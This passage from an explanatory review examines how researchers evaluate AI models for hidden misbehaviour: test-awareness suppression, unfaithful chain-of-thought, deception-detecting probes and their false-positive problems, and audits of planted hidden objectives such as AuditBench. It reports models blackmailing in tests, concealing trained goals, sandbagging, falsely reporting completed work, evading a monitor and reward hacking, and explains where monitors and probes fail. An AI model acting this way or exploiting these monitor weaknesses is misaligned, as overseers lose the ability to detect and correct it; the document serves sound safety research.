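The agreement between 7% and 8–9% is weaker evidence than it looks. Both experiments studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same company ran both, and the 180 runs came from only six prompts, which the researchers had also used to choose the tokens. In the second experiment, though, a different method of finding the directions led to the same conclusion. The researchers do not claim that all misaligned reasoning would appear in the lens. A well-practised behaviour might not depend on the part of the activations that the lens reads, just as the model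 still continues a Spanish passage fluently after researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" there.

Results on other models are mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed awareness of tests in two models and found no increase in their self-preservation scores. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, only 0.8% of responses showed signs of awareness before suppression, so there was little to suppress. Steering that model towards awareness lowered its score from 56.7% to 39.9%, which fits the idea that models behave better when they suspect a test.

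### From the tests to real use

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of the tempting situations it meets. It misbehaves at rate $b_1$ when it suspects a test and at rate $b_0$ when it does not. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in such situations is

$$b = s\,b_1 + (1-s)\,b_0.$$

If the model suspects most tests, the tests mainly measure $b_1$. In real use, $b_0$ matters more because the model probably has less reason for suspicion. With $b_1 = 0$ and $b_0 = 8\%$, a model that suspected a test in 80% of situations would misbehave in 1.6% of them, and one that suspected a test in 10% would misbehave in 7.2%.

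Steering is meant to measure $b_0$ without a scenario that the model finds convincing. It succeeds only if the steered model behaves like one that really has no suspicion, and nobody has checked this. Even an exact value of $b_0$ for these scenarios would apply only to similar situations, and few real users put an AI assistant in a position to blackmail an executive. The two experiments show that zero misconduct on these tests was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, but they don't measure the rate of misconduct in real use.

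Anthropic expects a model's awareness of being tested to matter less in more realistic tests. It also says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough, and that evaluators need to see it act in realistic high-stakes settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took real tasks from its staff's use of an AI coding tool and ran them in its testing environment, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model given such a task could reasonably infer from the task alone that it is in a test.

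The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included another suppression experiment, and in June 2026 the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests and did not always put this awareness into words.

These experiments partly answer Krishnan's demand that interpretability do better than direct measurement. The ordinary test gave zero, and access to the model's internals showed that this result depended partly on the model's suspicion. But nobody gave a second team the same time to make the scenarios more convincing, so a good black-box evaluator might have found the same thing.

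### The model's own account

A rejected loan applicant already has reason to distrust the bank's explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the bank expects her to use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest, whether or not it is informative. Methods such as SHAP and LIME make this easy, because a single decision has many possible explanations and the bank can choose one that suits it without anyone noticing.

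Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. They class debugging as cooperative because everyone involved wants the system to work. But they count only people as parties, not the model. If the model conceals something, the developer and the auditor can both be misled even if they are completely honest with each other.

Many models give their own account of their reasoning in a chain of thought, which they write out before they answer. Research published in 2025 showed that this account can omit what drove the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results of Chen and colleagues, who added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

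Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and information that appeared to come from the grading system. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training and family predicted the rate better than its size did. Three methods of classifying the same responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a person who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

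Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without them. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered correctly that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, by comparing their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered "no" again, arguing that comparing places on different continents this way makes no sense. The reasoning never mentioned that the order of the names had affected the answer.

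By a strict criterion, GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13.49% of question pairs, DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 0.04%. The hint experiments found much higher rates of omission, but the results are compatible because the rates are calculated over different sets of cases. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they knew a hint had changed the answer, whereas these percentages are shares of all question pairs, most of which the models may have answered without bias. The researchers who tested the question pairs also allow that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so this, rather than bias, may explain some of the inconsistent pairs.

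A model may leave something out of its written reasoning without trying to conceal it. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, the opposite of what we would expect if it were hiding misconduct. But when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Written reasoning can still help catch misconduct that appears in it, as other researchers Young cites have argued, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that no misconduct occurred.

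*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that FAR.AI trained to include the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying it even when an interrogator said it would soon be decommissioned because of the goal unless it confessed. It confessed only when given a password. Because FAR.AI trained the model to deny the goal, the experiment shows that such denial is possible, but not that it arises on its own.

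Distrust is needed in other settings too, and differs here only in degree. An applicant dealing with a bank that has something to hide needs claims she can check against independent evidence, such as a payslip, and an engineer tests a repair instead of asking the model whether it worked. Evaluators can check a model's statements about itself in the same way, but they have less evidence to check them against.

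### Negative claims and rare cases

Engineers who build safety-critical software routinely make universal claims. For example, the claim that two valves never open together covers every input the controller could receive. Even the engineer who repairs the bank's model makes a broad negative claim when she says the repair broke nothing else. A bank that says religion does not affect its decisions makes one too.

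Such claims are easier to support when someone can specify the failure. A program can check whether two valves are open, but no one has a complete definition of a dangerous property in a language model. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted the same about fairness, so the problem is old, but evaluators now face more of it. It is also unclear how complete a search of the model's features would have to be. When Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found no features related to deception or secrecy, but it called its experiments "far from airtight" and did not treat the result as proof that there was nothing to find.

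Rare failures are also familiar from other technologies. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, gave some patients massive overdoses because of a fault that appeared only when an operator corrected the settings very quickly. Most treatments went normally, and ordinary testing had missed the fault. The same statistics apply to rare failures in a medical device and in a language model, so rarity is only a difference of degree.

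A concealing model is hard to catch by testing because it can recognise tests, and it might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is watching. Testers who try enough combinations of keystrokes will eventually trigger a fault like the Therac-25's, but no number of recognisable tests would trigger the model's misbehaviour. This difficulty doesn't depend on the misbehaviour being rare, since a model that behaved badly in half of all real conversations and never in a test would be just as hard to catch.

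### Methods that have to last

A probe trained on one model will not generally work on the next, because the next model may represent the same concept differently. Before comparing versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked that the sparse autoencoder it had trained on one version still reconstructed the activations of the others. Software engineers also rerun their diagnostic tools after an update, but evaluators have more to recheck because a new model can differ from the old one in ways nobody designed.

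Optimising a model against a detector can also make the detector less effective, because the training may reward undetected misconduct as well as good behaviour. Credit scoring and software testing have similar problems. Loan applicants can manipulate their debt ratios, and FAR.AI trained a model to write code that passed the one available test by returning the expected answer, without solving the general task. A weaker model that checked the code approved it, although its instructions warned against this trick. An engineer would respond with tests that the programmer had not seen, and evaluators can likewise keep some of their methods out of training. How well a method survives training is therefore another difference of degree, though failure may do much more harm in AI safety.

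### An answer that no one can observe

After repairing the bank's model, an engineer can see whether it still misreads incomes. The standards for debugging depend on observable results like this. An evaluator who concludes that a model has no hidden objective has no comparable result to observe, because the conclusion is about what the model would do in situations that have not arisen.

Explanations given to users seem to face the same difficulty. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision has no single true explanation against which to check the bank's. But these explanations can be judged partly by their effects. A researcher can observe whether applicants who receive an explanation contest more of the wrong decisions, or whether loan officers overrule more of the model's errors.

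Researchers cannot directly observe even whether a model took a particular prompt for a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain why the obvious checks fail. Asking the model changes the input, and its answer does not reveal what it recognised the first time. The source of the prompt does not settle the question either, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and ordinary users sometimes test models too. Measuring unexpressed awareness therefore requires creating cases where the answer is known, so Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to signal its awareness.

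Possible concealment changes the problem in kind, because applying the engineer's standard more strictly means comparing more results with known outcomes, and here there are no known outcomes to compare them with. It also makes a model's ability to recognize tests far more serious. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring true emissions on ordinary roads, where the cars ran as they did for their owners. The equivalent for a language model is to observe its conduct in real use, but if the danger is a single catastrophic act, that observation comes only after the harm is done.

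## How would we know that a deception detector works?

A good detector flags most deceptive responses (high recall) and wrongly flags few honest ones (a low false positive rate). To measure these rates, researchers need responses they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples for the kind of deception that matters most for safety. They consider this the main obstacle to progress.

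### What counts as deception

Suppose a bank's model tells an applicant that the bank never received her payslip, although it did. The model may have misread her file. It may have been playing a dishonest clerk in a staff training exercise, where nobody would take the statement as true. Or its activations may encode that the payslip arrived, while the model repeats a phrase that training rewarded, without aiming to mislead her.

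Strategic deception is narrower than any of these. Smith and colleagues define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The bank's model would be strategically deceiving the applicant if it denied having the payslip to get her to drop her complaint.

This definition depends on what the model believes and wants, which researchers often cannot determine from a transcript. Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. They borrow their test from research on animals. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may know that its owner will misunderstand, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way and see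 whether its false statements change as a deceiver's would.

One of their cases is a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question. Until then, nobody knows whether a perfect detector of strategic deception should flag the model.

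### Why examples are hard to label

Models have rarely deceived people without prompting, so researchers often put them in invented situations that encourage deception. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and must tell the President whether they are safe after a security incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK labels the answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like these, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The question may have drawn Gemini's attention to how artificial the scenarios were, but its answers make it plausible that it was writing fiction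 rather than trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini claimed to be Qwen and usually kept doing so after the researchers told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini identified as Gemini again after the same instruction. Smith and colleagues infer that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a dataset that labels the claim a lie would mark a detector wrong for correctly classifying it as honest.

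Labels can miss deception too. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know that the building has rodents. The model admitted to a minor pest problem but made up reassuring details, including a professional pest control service. MASK's procedure labelled this answer honest because it checks only whether the staff knew about the rodents, and the model had not denied that they did.

One way around these problems is to use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead. Labels for these cases are usually clear, but testing only on them cannot show whether a detector catches deception that the model does not write out. Another way is to train a model to lie. But a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only to react to the name, and checking whether training has given a model a particular belief is as hard as checking any other belief.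 Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on simple lies may work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test this.

### Apollo Research's probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers then filled in the same reply to both prompts, the beginning of a factual statement such as "The blue whale is the". They cut the last few words so that the probe could not learn from whether the finished sentence was true. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations which instruction the model had received. To score a new response, the probe averages its scores across the response's tokens.

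The researchers tested the probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test, among other cases. They reported recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens in ordinary responses exceeded it, but the method called for 1% of whole responses. When they corrected the threshold, recall fell to 73.2%.

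The probe also seems to detect something broader than deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) cites work which found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that similar probes detect whether a model has been instructed to deceive, and cannot distinguish successful from failed deception. They may flag a correct answer from a model that was told to lie. Such a flag could still be a useful warning, but a model with a hidden objective of its own would have no such instruction in its prompt.

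### Lies of different kinds

Many studies report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's prompts on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. The probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt told the model to lie. On MASK's questions about known facts it scored 0.374, which means it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

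They then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The pair that did best on held-out examples raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, but someone monitoring a model would not have those results. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A near-perfect score on the kind of deception a probe was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it will detect other kinds.

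*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes transferred to sycophantic lying much better in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Training a model as an assistant may therefore change how it represents some lies.

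Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they had learned to tell in training. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is good evidence that it knew the answers. For the learned lies, they trained 13 model organisms. One of these believed its user was a woman. It used feminine verb forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

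The researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest responses it correctly passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

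The AUROC of Apollo's method fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of the failure probably came from setting the threshold on ordinary requests. This doesn't help an evaluator much, because they have to choose a threshold before knowing which answers are lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may help as one tool among several, but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

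Any test of a deception detector can include only lies that some method has already exposed. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The lies that no method has exposed may be harder to catch.

### Falsehoods instead of intentions

If intent is too hard to label, researchers can look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its reason for making them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls these knowing falsehoods and accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model affirms it once researchers remove the pressure to deny it, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

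The researchers, from FAR.AI, built a training set of 163,016 conversations in which the conversation itself shows whether the final statement is false. In a typical conversation, the model gives a wrong answer to a question, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and it replies "Yes". A check with another model suggested that about 0.74% of the labels were wrong. The researchers also used larger probes than Apollo's, some of which combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

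They tested these probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and scored the activations at the reply. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the unauthorised steps than Kimi K3, a language model that read the transcript without the agent's reasoning. Both had a false positive rate of 1%. Krishnan's argument implies that such comparisons are needed, and in this one the white-box method did better. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so the false positive rate might be higher on other data.

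The researchers also trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, a probe detected 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the user was on the free tier, the probe detected only 2% of the same denials. The training had made the model behave normally with free users, and the researchers suggest that in those conversations it may not "believe" that it has the goal.

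That may be true, but if every miss can be explained by a missing belief, no result would count against the detector. The researchers tested this explanation on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The probe could barely distinguish the model's false denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63), but the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. This supports their explanation, although the example also made the lie easier to detect by adding evidence against the denial to the conversation. An evaluator who had tested the Bird Labs model only as a free user would still have missed its goal, whatever the model believes.

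Access to activations did not clearly help with these hidden goals. A simpler method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and to denying that it lied. Its median AUROC across eight trained models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Another way to avoid judging intent is to compare what an agent reports with what it did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressures such as a faulty tool or an order from a supposed superior. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowed queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The record shows that the report was false, whatever the model intended. A language model compared the reports with the records and judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, but none of Claude Opus 5's.

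The researchers trained a probe to detect false claims like this one, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained such claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still have poor recall at the strict thresholds a monitor would need.

The false positive rates are also less strict than they look, because they apply to each turn, while recall applies to whole runs. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, of honest runs of that length, and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. Gemini made the false claims, but the probe read the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The result shows that false reports can be detected from another model's activations,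 but it is not evidence about what happened inside Gemini.

### Misuse and reward hacking

Some of the most successful probes detect things that are easier to label than deception, such as misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with something harmful like a cyberattack. An expert can usually label misuse by reading the request, because the evidence is mostly there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind developed at Google DeepMind. Security experts labelled attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers trained probes on short requests and conversations, then tested them on other material, including requests buried in very long stretches of code. When they set the threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times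 as heavily as missed attacks.

The probe they selected for further tests had these results:

| Type of request | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary short requests | – | 0.7% |
| Ordinary requests with very long code | – | 1.2% |
| Harmless short security questions | – | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | – | 11.5% |
| Short attack requests | 91.4% | – |
| Attack requests within very long code | 97.0% | – |
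| Attacks spread over a conversation | 73.8% | – |
| Attacks using known ways around safeguards | 97.6% | – |
| Attacks disguised as stories by another model | 57.5% | – |

The results for long code depended on the probe's design. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks in long code, because the harmless code diluted the signal. The selected probe instead uses the short stretch of text with the highest score. Apollo's probe also takes an average, so it might miss one deceptive sentence in a long response for the same reason.

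Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, which judged only the requests where the probe was uncertain. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini. This shows that probes can be practical at scale, but the experts' labels described the user's request rather than the model's intentions.

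The other case is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem itself. The model may do this openly, so reward hacking need not involve deception. Researchers can often identify it by comparing the model's actions with its instructions.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It compared average activations on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about processors designed to do well on speed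 tests rather than in normal use. This suggests that the direction is related to gaming a measure, though a few strong examples cannot show how often it responds to other things. According to Goodfire, its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, and the probes also work well outside their training data.

A behaviour this common is also much easier to monitor. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 99% of the runs it flags will involve reward hacking.

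### When deception is rare

A much smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be correct if deception were rare. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000,000 responses are deceptive. With 95% recall, the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of responses is deceptive, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are right is

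$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Better recall would hardly help here. Even a detector that caught all 100 deceptive responses would be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right, there could be only 95 false ones, which requires a false positive rate of

$$f = \frac{95}{999{,}900} \approx 0.0095\%,$$

or about one honest response in 10,500. For nine in ten to be right, the rate would have to be about one in 95,000.

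It takes a lot of data to show that a detector is this accurate. Even if it raised no false alarms, a researcher would need to test it on a random sample of about 31,500 honest responses to be 95% confident that its true false alarm rate was below 0.0095%. *AgentDecept* tested its probe for false claims on 295 runs without such claims. Researchers could collect far more responses from ordinary use, but at the rate in this example about three in every 31,500 would be deceptive, so they would have to investigate each alarm before calling it false.

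A detector can save work even if most of the responses it flags are not deceptive. The 10,094 flagged responses include 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, and someone reading responses chosen at random would have to read about 950,000 to expect to find as many. This works well for misuse, where an expert can usually judge each request. With strategic deception, the reader may be unable to tell which 95 are deceptive, for the same reasons that the test examples were hard to label.

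A second detector could narrow the list. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, two probes that both respond to fiction as well as deception would wrongly flag many of the same stories.

These figures matter most when acting on an alarm would be disruptive. An extra check on a single response is easy to run, but Smith and colleagues point out that a developer would need good evidence that a detector works before halting a model's deployment because of it, especially if nothing in the model's behaviour confirmed the alarm.

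### Testing a measure without labels

Researchers can test whether a measure changes when it should, even if nobody knows the right answer in any single case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, using a natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They could not observe what the model believed, but they could create conditions that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test.

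For each transcript, the researchers took activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had the autoencoder describe them. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, as "this is a safety evaluation context" did. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed awareness. Two of them judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

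To compare tests with ordinary use, the researchers first ran the method on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool. It flagged two, or 4%, which they took as an approximate noise floor. They then applied it to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

In the second manipulation, they steered the model towards or away from awareness of tests, using directions from prompts that did or did not say that a test was under way. In all six evaluations where they steered both ways, the measure rose and fell as predicted. In the third, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a casual message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure fell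 or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering result is the least informative of the three because it shows that the autoencoder can detect a direction researchers added to the activations, but not that the model's own suspicions take that form. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because they changed only the text, but they may have removed features that the autoencoder associates with tests, whether or not the model drew any conclusion from them. The two false alarms in ordinary use suggest this problem, since both occurred in conversations about designing evaluations. On a coding benchmark, the judge counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model might recognise a familiar type of problem without concluding that it is being tested.

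The noise floor is also uncertain, because two transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored just above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is uncalibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. The measure flags a transcript if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens mentions a test, a rule they call arbitrary. If each token independently had a 0.5% chance of producing such a description, sampling 50 tokens would flag 22% of transcripts and sampling 100 would flag 39%, with no change in the model. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. These mentions took up a small part of long responses, so the 50 tokens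 probably missed them, and descriptions of neighbouring tokens gave no sign that the model was aware of the test. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test deception detectors without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models would play a game in which lying well helps a player win. Without a detector, each should win about half the time. If one player wins more often after receiving a detector, the detector is providing useful information. The researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector might pick up only on a player's role, which in some games largely determines who lies. They would also need to compare how much the detector helps with how much it helps to read the opponent's written reasoning, which may already expose most of the lies.

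## How would we know that an audit can find a hidden objective?

A deception detector scores one response at a time, whereas an alignment audit systematically investigates a whole model for undesired objectives or behaviours and ends in a report. Auditors may question the model, read its activations or search its training data. If they find nothing, the report alone cannot show whether the model is sound or the audit missed something.

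To measure how often audits miss flaws, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One group plants the flaw, investigators who do not know what it is try to find it, and the first group checks their report against the known answer. Governments test airport security in a similar way, by sending inspectors through with fake weapons and counting how many the screeners miss. Ordinary screening records cannot show this number. In both cases, the result may not hold for other kinds of flaw or weapon.

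### Behaviours, causes and objectives

Several of these tests use a model organism introduced in a 2025 study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. The invented study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

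An auditor who notices that the model keeps adding chocolate to recipes has found a behaviour, and one who traces the habit to the documents has found a cause. To find the objective, the auditor has to show that the model adds chocolate because it expects reward models to score the answer highly. This is harder to establish, but knowing the objective can help the auditor predict what the model will do in untested situations. In this case, the auditor would predict that the model may also act on the five reward-model preferences that nobody trained it to act on.

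An auditor can find many of a model's behaviours without finding its objective. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, and tried it on a replica of this organism based on Llama 3.3 70B. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but even with the add-on it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

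*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original 2025 game found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success depended crucially on access to the training data. Such games need skilled auditors, and the same people cannot play twice because they already know the answer. More recent studies have often used AI agents as investigators, which can start afresh any number of times.

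### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third passes the tests for impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

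Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, because they suspected that the training method would affect how easy the audit was. Two learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess. For one model in each pair they used only examples of evasive answers, and for the other they also penalised confessions, which made it more secretive.

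The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

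With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It mostly found behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The best tool was black-box and raised the success rate to 58.0%. It gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual markers of a conversation, and a second language model writes many different openings. A similar tool that made the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and one that made it continue a reply whose first words were already written reached 51.6%. Without the second model, all three tools did no better than chat.

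The 58.0% is an average of very different results. On the models that had learned from documents, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stricter training. Since each of the four groups has 14 models, this implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Text completion may do well on the document-trained models because it brings out material like the documents they learned from. A flaw that arose in another way might leave no such material.

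The effect of the five white-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. Among models given the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but left it at about 34% on those trained on conversations. Among models given the stricter training, the agent did worse with the tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on those trained on documents and 3.8 on those trained on conversations. Averaged over all four groups, the gain from the tools was close to zero.

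One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, pulled that average down. Agents that had it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, which implies that the other four white-box tools averaged 38% or 39%. The most useful were another form of steering and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, because features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. Two black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

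Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% on AuditBench with their add-on. They compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, only one point lower.

### Why useful evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative output when tested alone but did not help the agent succeed. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

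Agents often did not use a good tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the first words of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

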